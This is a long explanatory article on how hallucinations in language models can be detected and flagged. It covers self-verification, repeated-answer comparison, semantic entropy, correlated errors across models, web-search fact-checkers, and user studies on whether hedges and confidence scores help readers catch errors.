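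In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow a process much like Chain-of-Verification. The model answers a question, writes and answers a second question that tests the first answer, and then answers the original question again. If its two answers to the original question conflict, it declines to answer. The training examples include wrong answers, but the researchers excluded these from what the model learned to imitate, so that it would learn to check answers without learning the errors.

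One version of the method cut Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers from 22.0% to 10.0% of trivia questions, while its right answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.7%. Qwen2.5 7B's wrong answers fell from 32.2% to 10.5%, but its right answers fell further than Gemma's, from 67.1% to 61.1%. The method removes many errors before a reader sees them, but it doesn't mark the ones that remain.

Other groups are working on longer answers. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes training a model to break its reasoning into separate claims, give each a confidence score and write the final answer from that list. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) includes instructions for rewriting sentences with confidence scores as natural prose, using hedges that match each score and leaving the facts unchanged. Hedges read better than markers, but they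 are easier to overlook. Readers also can't tell from the wording whether "probably" reflects a score or a habit of style.

These experiments used research models, so they don't show whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or any other commercial product has had similar training. A chatbot may flag or hedge some statements without being asked, but unless its developer publishes what share of its false statements get flagged, readers have no basis for treating the unflagged statements as checked.

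## Comparing repeated answers and using a second model as checker

A model can give an uncertain answer without flagging it, but asking the same question again in a new conversation may reveal the uncertainty. When asked for Kalai's birthday three times, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates. A reader who saw all three would know that at least two were wrong without looking anything up.

Repeated answers vary because a model picks each fragment of text partly at random, favouring those with a high probability. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. A model gives most of the probability to "footballer" after "Lionel Messi is a", so repeated answers agree. Many professions are about equally likely after "John Smith is a", so the answers differ.

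A few matching answers are weak evidence that the answer is correct. Suppose a model gives one date 70% of the time and another 30%. The chance that three new conversations all produce the same date is 0.7³ + 0.3³, or 37%. It falls to 17% with five conversations and 3% with ten. A mismatch is stronger evidence of an error, since two incompatible dates can't both be right.

As with Chain-of-Verification, the reader should turn off memory features. Web search also weakens the test. If the model finds the same page in every conversation, matching answers may only reflect what that page says.

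### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues automated the comparison. They had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then 20 more passages on each subject with the randomness turned up. For every sentence in each original passage, their program asked ChatGPT whether each of the 20 others supported it. The sentence's score was the share of those 20 that didn't support it, so a sentence supported by only 5 of the 20 scored 0.75.

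Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Each method's score is the average share of its flags that were correct as the cut-off for flagging moved from strict to lenient. Flagging at random would score 73%, the best method based on GPT-3's own probabilities scored 88%, and SelfCheckGPT scored 93%. A harder task was to find wholly invented sentences in passages that GPT-3 had not invented throughout. SelfCheckGPT scored 53% on this task, and flagging at random would score 30%.

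Replacing the 20 repeats with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, an independent source, raised the 53% to 65%. Using 20 repeats instead of four helped little when the program ranked whole passages by accuracy. The correlation between its scores and human scores rose only from 0.76 to 0.78.

Current models make far fewer errors in a short biography than GPT-3 did, so a smaller share of the flags would be correct.

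### Grouping answers by meaning

Two answers can differ in wording and still agree. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France, but a program that compares words would count them as different. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers before measuring how much they vary. Their method has three steps:

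1. The model answers the question ten times.
2. A second program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. The program calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread.

In the simplest version, p is the share of the answers in a group, and

entropy = −Σ p ln p

where the sum covers all the groups. Here are three ways that ten answers could split:

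| Split | Calculation | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally common answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | −1 ln 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 7–3 | −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 | 0.61 | 1.8 |
| 4–3–3 | −0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.3 ln 0.3 | 1.09 | 3.0 |

The last column, e raised to the power of the entropy, is easier to interpret. A 4–3–3 split has about as much uncertainty as an even three-way split. Ten different answers would have an entropy of 2.30. Entropy doesn't show which group is right, so in a 7–3 split the three could be the correct ones.

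A fuller version also uses the probability the model gave to each answer, which chatbot users normally can't see. The count-based version performed about as well.

Grouping answers by meaning takes judgment. The researchers asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only 1998. The program treated these as different meanings and wrongly marked the answer as doubtful. A person comparing the answers by hand can judge whether the difference matters for the question.

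Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 (0.5 is chance) across 30 combinations of models and question sets. A method that showed the model its various answers and asked whether the main one was true averaged 0.70. These were small and medium-sized open models from 2023, so the scores are a poor guide to what to expect from current models. Semantic entropy also takes a lot of computation, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) tries to estimate it with less.

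Longer answers need another step, because two biographies can differ just by covering different parts of a life. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and, for each claim, had a model write questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. This found errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. A reader can do the same by asking one of the Chain-of-Verification questions in several new conversations.

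### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right mutation and sometimes a similar one. But if a model has learned a common misconception, it may give the same wrong answer every time. The entropy is then zero, as it would be for a fact the model knows well.

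Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this blind spot in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They collected four open models' wrong answers to trivia and science questions, then had each model answer the same questions 15 more times. If all 15 answers matched the original, they classed the error as self-consistent. They then tested how well different methods separated each kind of error from right answers. The figures below are averages over the four models and two question sets.

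| Method | AUROC on errors that varied | AUROC on errors that repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the answer's fragments | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Semantic entropy did best on the errors that varied and worst on those that repeated. It scored slightly below chance on the repeated errors because they have almost no entropy, while some right answers vary a little, which makes them look more doubtful. That result follows almost directly from the definitions of the two kinds of error.

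How often repeated errors occur is more informative. Across nine model sizes, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If that trend continues in newer models, comparing repeated answers will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so we can't tell from this study whether the trend holds for today's leading chatbots.

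Varying answers to a repeated question are therefore a good reason to look something up, but ten identical answers don't justify skipping the check.

### How often different models make the same mistake

A second model may not share the first one's misconceptions. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B kept repeating one, but other studies have found much more overlap between models' errors.

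*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

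The 9.6% is a share of all the first model's repeated errors, including those on questions the second model got right, while the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong. A second model will often expose an error by giving the right answer, but when it is also wrong, it is quite likely to be wrong in the same way.

More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. After allowing for accuracy, models from the same developer agreed on errors only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different developers. Checking an answer with another company's chatbot is sensible, but the two chatbots' errors won't be independent.

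The effect on agreement can be large. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 4 questions. The second column below shows the case where both are wrong on 12 and choose the same wrong option 60% of the time.

| | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Only one right | 32 | 16 |
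| Both wrong, with different answers | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| Share of matching answers that are wrong | 2% | 9% |

When the two models share errors, their agreement lowers the chance that the first model is wrong from 20% to 9%, and flagging every disagreement catches 64% of the first model's errors. If their errors were unrelated, agreement would lower that chance to 2%, and flagging disagreements would catch 93% of the errors.

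Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the overlap between models' errors. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), raw agreement depends on how many answers are available and how tempting the wrong ones are. Two models guessing an obscure birthday have 364 wrong dates to choose from, so they would rarely pick the same one by chance. But when a wrong answer is tempting enough to attract both models, their agreement still misleads the reader.

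#### Asking more than two models

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a study from October 2026, found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In the same study, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one. Still, a user may not know in advance which model is best, so a vote could beat a poor choice.

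Sometimes all models get the same question wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models all failed on the same 16 of 480 questions in one test and the same 6 of 200 in another. These counts are small, but far higher than the overlap in errors between pairs of models would predict. The excess remained when the comparison included only one model from each company.

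A September 2026 study of models that judge which of two replies is better puts a number on the lost information. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For all pairs among the six leading judges, the figure was 0.44. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

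n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of judges and r is their average correlation. With n = 6 and r = 0.44, it gives 1.9, so six judges are worth about two independent ones. Pairs of one leading model and one open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07 on the same test. A less similar checker may thus add more information, though the open-weight models were also less accurate.

A reader should give the second model only the original question, not the first answer. If the two answers differ, the reader knows what to look up. Even if they match, an important statement needs an independent source.

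### Checkers that search the web

An automated checker can look for that source itself. A well-known example is the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, or SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024. *Confirmation bias* (2025) and *SAGE* (2025) describe how it works:

1. A language model splits an answer into individual facts.
2. For each fact, it writes search queries and sends them to Google.
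3. It reasons about whether the results support the fact.
4. It labels the fact supported, unsupported or irrelevant.

SAFE reads the short snippets on the results page, not the pages themselves. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) gives two examples of the errors this causes. SAFE marked as unsupported a true statement that the actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. His Wikipedia page has several paragraphs about them, but the snippets didn't make this clear. SAFE also accepted a false statement that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations, after five searches returned repetitive and misleading snippets.

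As in *FActScore*, a verdict of "unsupported" may only mean that the checker found no evidence for the claim. The result also depends on the source. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes checking the same biographical claims by web search and against the subject's Wikipedia article, which supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. It therefore helps to read the evidence behind each verdict.

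#### How accurate current checkers are

Reported accuracy varies with the difficulty of the claims and the evidence available. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The models had to give each claim one of the site's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers measured performance with macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds the claims that deserve each rating without applying that rating to others.

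Standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 from memory. Reasoning barely helped, and web search helped only moderately, although PolitiFact's own articles were online. GPT-4o reached 0.90 when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles, but each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the model mainly had to find the right summary and copy the rating. This shows that models can match a claim to an existing fact-check, but not that they can check a new one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and choosing among six ratings is harder than deciding between true and false.

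AI judges in *NewsBench* (2026) had a simpler choice between two verdicts and reached a macro F1 of 0.69 against experts' verdicts on claims in AI-written news. The experts agreed only moderately with each other, at 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They mostly disagreed about how strict to be, such as how much evidence a claim about "most states" needs. A checker can't score much better on claims with no settled right answer.

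The most relevant test for ordinary chatbot users may be in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026). They took 1,913 claims from 11 models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators judged each claim against web pages from vetted organisations. Of the claims the annotators could settle, 21% were false.

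All six models tested as checkers were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supporting details. For example, if someone asks whether an ambulance is free in Japan, a checker is more likely to misjudge the claim about the fee than a background fact. An average score hides this weakness because only a quarter of the claims answered the question directly. The checkers also did worse when they had to find the relevant passage in longer or multiple sources. The gap between the best and worst models tripled when they had to choose the source themselves.

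Checkers also have trouble recognising when the evidence is inconclusive. The annotators couldn't confirm or refute 29% of the claims, even with an average of more than nine pages to consult per claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (November 2026) found that when a checker searched the full Wikipedia collection, nearly all of its loss in accuracy was on claims labelled "not enough information". It called more of them true or false. The study didn't examine whether the evidence justified those verdicts, so some of the labels may be wrong instead.

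Long research reports are even harder to check. Huang and colleagues note that developers built most existing checkers for simple, self-contained facts. Their own checker, running on GPT-4.1, still misjudged more than a quarter of the hidden statements in *DeepFact*.

### When people let a model do the checking

An automated verdict is useful only if people can tell when to reject it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 people, who each judged 20 claims. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers, and half were false. One group saw only the claims, a second also saw ten Wikipedia passages for each claim, and a third saw a verdict and explanation that ChatGPT had written from those passages. A fourth saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim, and a fifth saw both the passages and the explanation.

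People who checked claims without passages or explanations were right 59% of the time. Those given passages were right 73% of the time and took 2.5 minutes per claim, while those given ChatGPT's explanations were right 74% of the time and took one minute. But the explanations helped only when ChatGPT's verdict was right, which was 78% of the time.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
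|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People did worse on claims that came with a wrong explanation than they did with no help. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, which suggests they didn't notice anything unusual. Many said they found the explanation convincing or knew too little about the subject to question it.

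Seeing both sides reduced this overreliance, but it also made people less accurate when ChatGPT was right. ChatGPT could make a false claim convincing by inventing a fact, as when it wrote that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, when he ranked fifth. People who saw both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim and did not do significantly better than people who saw only the passages.

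People who rejected a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called a claim about Charles Evans Hughes's death and burial false while giving details that confirmed it. Current models probably contradict themselves like this less often, which would make one of the easiest warning signs less common.

A more accurate model changes the balance. If q is the share of verdicts that are right, and people respond as they did in this experiment, explanations beat passages when

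0.87q + 0.35(1 − q) > 0.79q + 0.54(1 − q)

q > 0.70

With a checker that is right 95% of the time, people using explanations would be right about 84% of the time, compared with 78% for people using passages. They would also be faster on average. But they would still accept about two-thirds of the checker's wrong verdicts, which matters most when a single error could do serious harm.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a newer user study, found a similar problem. People checked AI-generated answers against a full document, passages retrieved from it or a model's explanation. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document and did about as well. Explanations were also quick to use, but people relied on them too much and made more mistakes. There was some evidence that long answers made the overreliance worse.

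#### News headlines

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger experiment with 2,159 Americans and 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, some saw fact-checks from people, and a control group saw neither. ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and the other two as unsure. It labeled three of the 20 true headlines as true, four as false, and 13 as unsure.

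The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points, while ChatGPT's lowered it by 4.5 points, which could be chance. The harm was clearer for some headlines. Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT labeled them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when it gave an uncertain verdict.

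The comparison with human fact-checks partly reflects ChatGPT's accuracy, since it judged only 21 of the 40 headlines correctly. Another group could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdicts. Those who looked were more likely to believe false headlines, even ones that ChatGPT had correctly called false. Because they chose to look, this difference doesn't show that the verdicts caused the belief.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (July 2026) reports an experiment with live chatbots and recent headlines. Wrong verdicts again changed what people believed, but overall the chatbots helped people tell true headlines from false ones, which ChatGPT 3.5 had not done in the earlier experiment. The researchers suggest three reasons for the difference: in the earlier experiment, the model had no web search or setup for fact-checking, the headlines varied more in age, and participants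 saw screenshots instead of talking to a chatbot. All three conditions changed at once, so the results can't show how much each one mattered.

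## Whether confidence scores and flags help people catch errors

A confidence score or flag can stop a reader from accepting a false statement only if it marks that statement and the reader notices the mark and believes it. The reader then has to reject the statement, or look it up and correctly conclude that it is false. Suppose an answer contains ten false statements and the model flags six of them. If the reader takes four of those flags seriously, looks up the four statements and finds that three are false, the flags have helped the reader catch three of the ten errors.

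Flags also change how people read the rest of the answer. Someone who assumes that unflagged text is safe may miss errors there that they would otherwise have noticed. Let c be the catch rate, r₁ the chance that the reader rejects a false statement with a flag, and r₂ the chance that the reader rejects one without a flag. The share of errors that the reader rejects is

c·r₁ + (1 − c)·r₂

Flags help only if readers reject a larger share of false statements with them than without them. Suppose a reader rejects 40% of false statements in an unmarked answer. In a flagged answer, the same reader rejects 70% of the false statements that are flagged but only 25% of those that aren't. If the flags mark 32% of the false statements, the rate for Gemma 3 27B on its own trivia mistakes, the reader rejects 39% overall, which is no better than without flags.

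To find out whether a signal helps, researchers need separate results for right and wrong answers. Measuring trust isn't enough, because a fall in trust could mean that people reject more errors or that they reject more true statements. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Hallucinations had greatly reduced trust in chatbots for 31% of them and hadn't changed it for 49%, but the survey didn't test whether the distrustful group caught more errors.

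### What readers take a hedge to mean

People respond strongly to the wording of an answer. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. These are some of the results:

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
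| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, so each phrase may have had only about 25 ratings, and the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance. The task also simulated trivia questions and did not use a real model's answers. It shows that readers notice and believe hedges, but not whether hedges help them find errors.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used real answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all since replaced. In the first part, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Their estimates barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60 (0.5 is chance). The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so they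 contained useful information about reliability that was missing from the explanations.

In the second part, the researchers prompted the models to write explanations with high, medium or low confidence, regardless of the models' internal probabilities, and showed them to another 179 people. People gave lower estimates when the explanations expressed doubt, and this held for all three models. Longer explanations raised people's estimates but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

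The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matches its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings from cases where the two agreed, such as a "not sure" explanation with a low internal probability. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

However, matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make people's own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to pick an answer, and across all the experiments they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Random guesses among the other three options would have been right about 20% of the time, so participants did better than chance but worse than the model.

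Participants in the experiment couldn't check answers they doubted, because they were told to answer the multiple-choice questions from their own knowledge and the model's response, and not to look up the short-answer questions. A reader who can open a reference book after seeing "I am not sure" is in a much better position. But the matched wording relied on the models' internal probabilities, which chatbot users normally don't have.

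### Hedges in the answer itself

For *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023 and let them consult any resource. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional search assistant, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

One group of 104 people saw the assistant's answers without hedges. A second group of 92 saw answers half of which began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", instead of a plain "Yes" or "No". A third group of 94 saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The remaining 114 people worked without the assistant. The table shows the share of questions each group answered correctly.

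| What people saw | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Answers without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 90.2% | 47.8% |

First-person hedges raised people's overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%, a statistically significant gain. The improvement with impersonal hedges could be due to chance. An exploratory analysis, which is less certain than the overall result, suggests that first-person hedges helped people reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. People who saw these hedges still accepted about half of the assistant's wrong answers, and people who never saw the assistant did better on the questions it got wrong.

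Since the assistant was wrong half the time, the experiment makes it look worse than a good chatbot would. If q is the share of answers that are right, and people behave as they did here, answers without hedges are better than no assistant when

0.885q + 0.330(1 − q) > 0.779q + 0.647(1 − q)

q > 0.75

With first-person hedges, the same calculation gives q > 0.58. Hedging made a mediocre assistant less harmful.

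#### Why random hedges helped

Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge was as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one, and readers couldn't use it to identify false answers. The results for hedged and unhedged answers within the two groups give some idea of how hedges could still help.

| Wording | Assistant wrong, no hedge | Assistant wrong, hedge | Assistant right, no hedge | Assistant right, hedge |
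|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 43.6% | 52.0% | 92–93% | 89.2% |
| Impersonal | 32.8% | 48.0% | 94.8% | 83.1% |

People who saw first-person hedges on some answers resisted 43.6% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw hedges. Seeing doubt on some answers seems to have made people more careful with the others. This is the opposite of what would happen if flags made unflagged text look safe, but impersonal hedges produced no such improvement.

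The same numbers can be used to estimate roughly how much a better signal would help. If every wrong answer had a first-person hedge and people reacted as they did here, they would resist 52.0% of the errors. If only 32% of wrong answers had one, they would resist about 46%. The difference is small because a hedge on a particular answer changed people's verdicts only modestly. Readers who had learned from experience that the hedges were reliable might react more strongly.

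Random hedging would be a bad policy for a more accurate model. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right. Putting an impersonal hedge on all of them would lead people to judge about 1.5 more of the ten wrong answers correctly, but about 10.5 fewer of the 90 right ones. When most answers are right, hedges help overall only if they fall mainly on the wrong ones.

#### What people did after seeing a hedge

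In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the unhedged ones. Without the assistant, the figure was 92.9%, so seeing any answer reduced searching far more than hedging increased it.

Participants' reports of their link use were less reliable. They said they had based 64% to 72% of their answers on the assistant's linked sources, but logs recorded a click on only 31% to 35% of the questions. Some participants may have read only the links' titles. One assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

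Of the 186 people who saw the hedges, 102 understood them as intended, as a sign that the assistant couldn't answer a particular question. But a few thought the system was avoiding liability or following a rule about medical advice, which gave them little reason to treat a hedge as a warning about the fact itself.

First-person hedges also made people least willing to use the assistant again. Their willingness averaged 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for answers without hedges. This may discourage developers from using first-person hedges, even though they helped people most.

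### Scores for a whole answer, a step or a word

A hedge at the start of an answer can't show which part is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether more detailed signals work better. The 192 participants lived in the United States and had used language models before. Nearly all had a degree, and none had a medical job. As in the earlier experiment, each person answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with the help of prepared answers, half of which were wrong. GPT-4o mini wrote these answers, and participants could open the links in them or search Google in a panel beside them.

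The researchers divided people into four groups of 48. One saw no scores, and the other three each saw a different display:

- **Whole answer:** a single percentage and a bar below the text, giving the uncertainty that the model had stated for its response.
- **Reasoning steps:** a diagram with the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score. The model stated these scores too, and a further calculation adjusted them.
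- **Words:** red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability. A slider let people hide the shading below a chosen level.

The shading is the most technical of the three. A word can consist of several fragments, so the program averaged the logarithms of their probabilities and converted the result into an uncertainty:

uncertainty = 1 − e^(average log probability)

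If a word is made of two fragments with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, their geometric mean is 0.6, so the word's uncertainty is 40%.

The results below are the paper's statistical estimates.

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Agreed overall | Own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 82.7% | 51.7% | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 65.7% | 61.7% |
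| Scores for steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Marks on words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 73.0% | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people reliably more accurate. Word marks significantly raised agreement with the model, from 67.4% to 73.0%, but people agreed more often with both right and wrong answers, so their accuracy hardly changed. The other two displays had no significant effect on agreement.

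#### Two sets of agreement figures

A table in the paper gives somewhat different figures from the text for how often people agreed with wrong answers: 47.2% without scores, 56.3% with a score for the whole answer, 50.6% with scores for steps and 58.3% with marks on words. The figures in the text come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and questions. The table probably gives unadjusted percentages, though this isn't stated in the paper.

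Word marks raised agreement with wrong answers by 5.6 percentage points according to the paper's text and by 11.1 according to its table. Neither figure proves that word marks made people worse at spotting errors in particular, because the paper has no separate test for wrong answers and found no significant evidence that the displays' effect on agreement depended on whether the model was right.

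#### Why marks on words may reassure

A word's probability measures how predictable the word was, not whether the claim is true. One of the wrong answers was that the drug spironolactone is officially approved in the US for treating acne. Once a model has written that, a sentence about the drug's established role in dermatology becomes predictable, so its words may get little shading. A harmless adjective may get more, because several others would have fitted equally well.

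A reader may see a page of mostly unshaded text and take it as a good sign. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, but the participants' comments are compatible with it. Some used the marks to find places worth checking, while others called them visual noise.

#### When a score replaces a check

People who saw scores for steps checked outside sources less often. They opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without scores, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also reported relying on the model's answer more often (74.3% of the time, compared with 67.5%). Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a form of checking and used it in place of outside sources. One participant who saw it said there was no need to verify because the tool had summarised the key information.

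The exact link figures may be unreliable. In the paper's table, one of the ranges for link-opening extends to 103.3%, which is impossible for a share of questions. The text also splits the 31.8% into 11.8% when the model was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, and those can't average to 31.8%. Web searches also dropped, which supports the general finding.

People who checked less agreed with 51.9% of the wrong answers, almost the same as the 51.7% in the group without scores. The diagram may have helped them as much as outside checking would have. Or outside checking may not have helped much, since people without scores opened many links and still accepted about half of the errors. Participants complained that some links were broken or irrelevant, and one who described searching the web carefully and being very confident in the results got only half of the questions right.

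With better sources, skipping the check would probably cost more, because the diagram contained only what the same model had written.

#### Were the scores too confident?

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that accuracy may not have improved because the scores were overconfident. This explanation doesn't fit well for the group that saw a score for the whole answer. Screenshots in the paper show the uncertainty for all four wrong answers and three of the four right ones.

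| Question | Model's answer | Uncertainty displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Did dupilumab receive US approval for asthma before chronic rhinosinusitis? | Wrong | 87% |
| Is there more antihistamine in Benadryl than Rhinocort? | Wrong | 75% |
| Is spironolactone approved in the US for treating acne? | Wrong | 55% |
| Is deep vein thrombosis a common side effect of Ocella? | Wrong | 42% |
| Is uveitis a common symptom of ankylosing spondylitis? | Right | 52% |
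| Is fever a common symptom of jock itch? | Right | 21% |
| Can an adult who has not had chickenpox get shingles? | Right | 7% |

In 11 of the 12 possible pairs of a wrong answer and a right one, the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Someone who reversed every answer with an uncertainty above 50% would have got five of these seven questions right, or 71%. The people who saw the scores averaged 61.7% over all eight questions.

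In this group of seven questions, the scores marked most of the errors, but readers did not reject more of them. Readers' average confidence in their own answers did fall, from 4.25 to 4.09 out of 5. Seven questions are far too few to show how good such scores usually are.

Some participants said they didn't understand how the system had calculated the scores. Others noticed that the scores didn't always match the quality of the answers. A few treated a score near 50% as a reason to investigate. A reader who doesn't know what a score means in practice can't easily decide whether 55% uncertainty is a reason to reject an answer or is normal for a hard question.

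### Helping readers choose what to check

Yes-or-no questions don't capture a problem for readers of long reports, who must decide what to check when they don't have time to check everything. Even an imperfect signal can help them choose. Suppose a text has 20 statements, four of them false, and the reader has time to check five. Checking five at random would find one error on average. A model that flags 60% of false statements and 10% of true ones would flag four statements on average, 2.4 of them false. Checking those four and one other would find about 2.5 errors.

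*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built to support this kind of choice. It highlights doubtful words, sentences and passages, and places where two parts of the text may conflict. A side panel lists them, most doubtful first. Selecting one opens a card that explains the concern and recommends a next step, such as a web search or a follow-up question.

The researchers ranked the passages with a program trained on 7,059 pieces of text from 150 model answers. A language model with web search had labelled each piece as supported or not, and the program learned to predict those labels from signals recorded while the answering model wrote. The ranking therefore uses information that an ordinary chatbot user doesn't have.

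Before building the system, the researchers watched 12 people read long answers and mark whatever seemed uncertain. Exact dates, numbers and names often made people suspicious, and they preferred to look those up because they could check them quickly with a search. They were more inclined to ask the model to explain vague or unfamiliar passages. They left some doubts unresolved when the point was unimportant or hard to verify, so readers may not check a flagged claim even if they believe the flag.

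Eighteen regular users of language models tested U-Lens against a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. They had to imagine preparing background material for a teammate, with a limited number of checks allowed. With U-Lens, they verified more efficiently, divided their effort better, found the work less demanding and felt better supported.

Feeling better supported is a preference and doesn't measure how many errors remain in the text that the teammate receives. The gains in efficiency and effort are more relevant, but both displays marked doubtful text, so the comparison can't show that either one helps people catch more errors than an unmarked answer would. It can only show that U-Lens organises doubts better than simple labels do. The group was also small and young (aged 18 to 26), and the answers came from a small model, Qwen3-8B.

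### Why the results differ

The experiments tested different parts of the process, which accounts for some of the disagreement.

| Study | Did the signal track errors? | Could people look things up? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Not tested | Not relevant to the measure | People relied less on hedged answers |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Yes, after the researchers selected matching cases | No | People judged the model's answers better, but their own were no more accurate |
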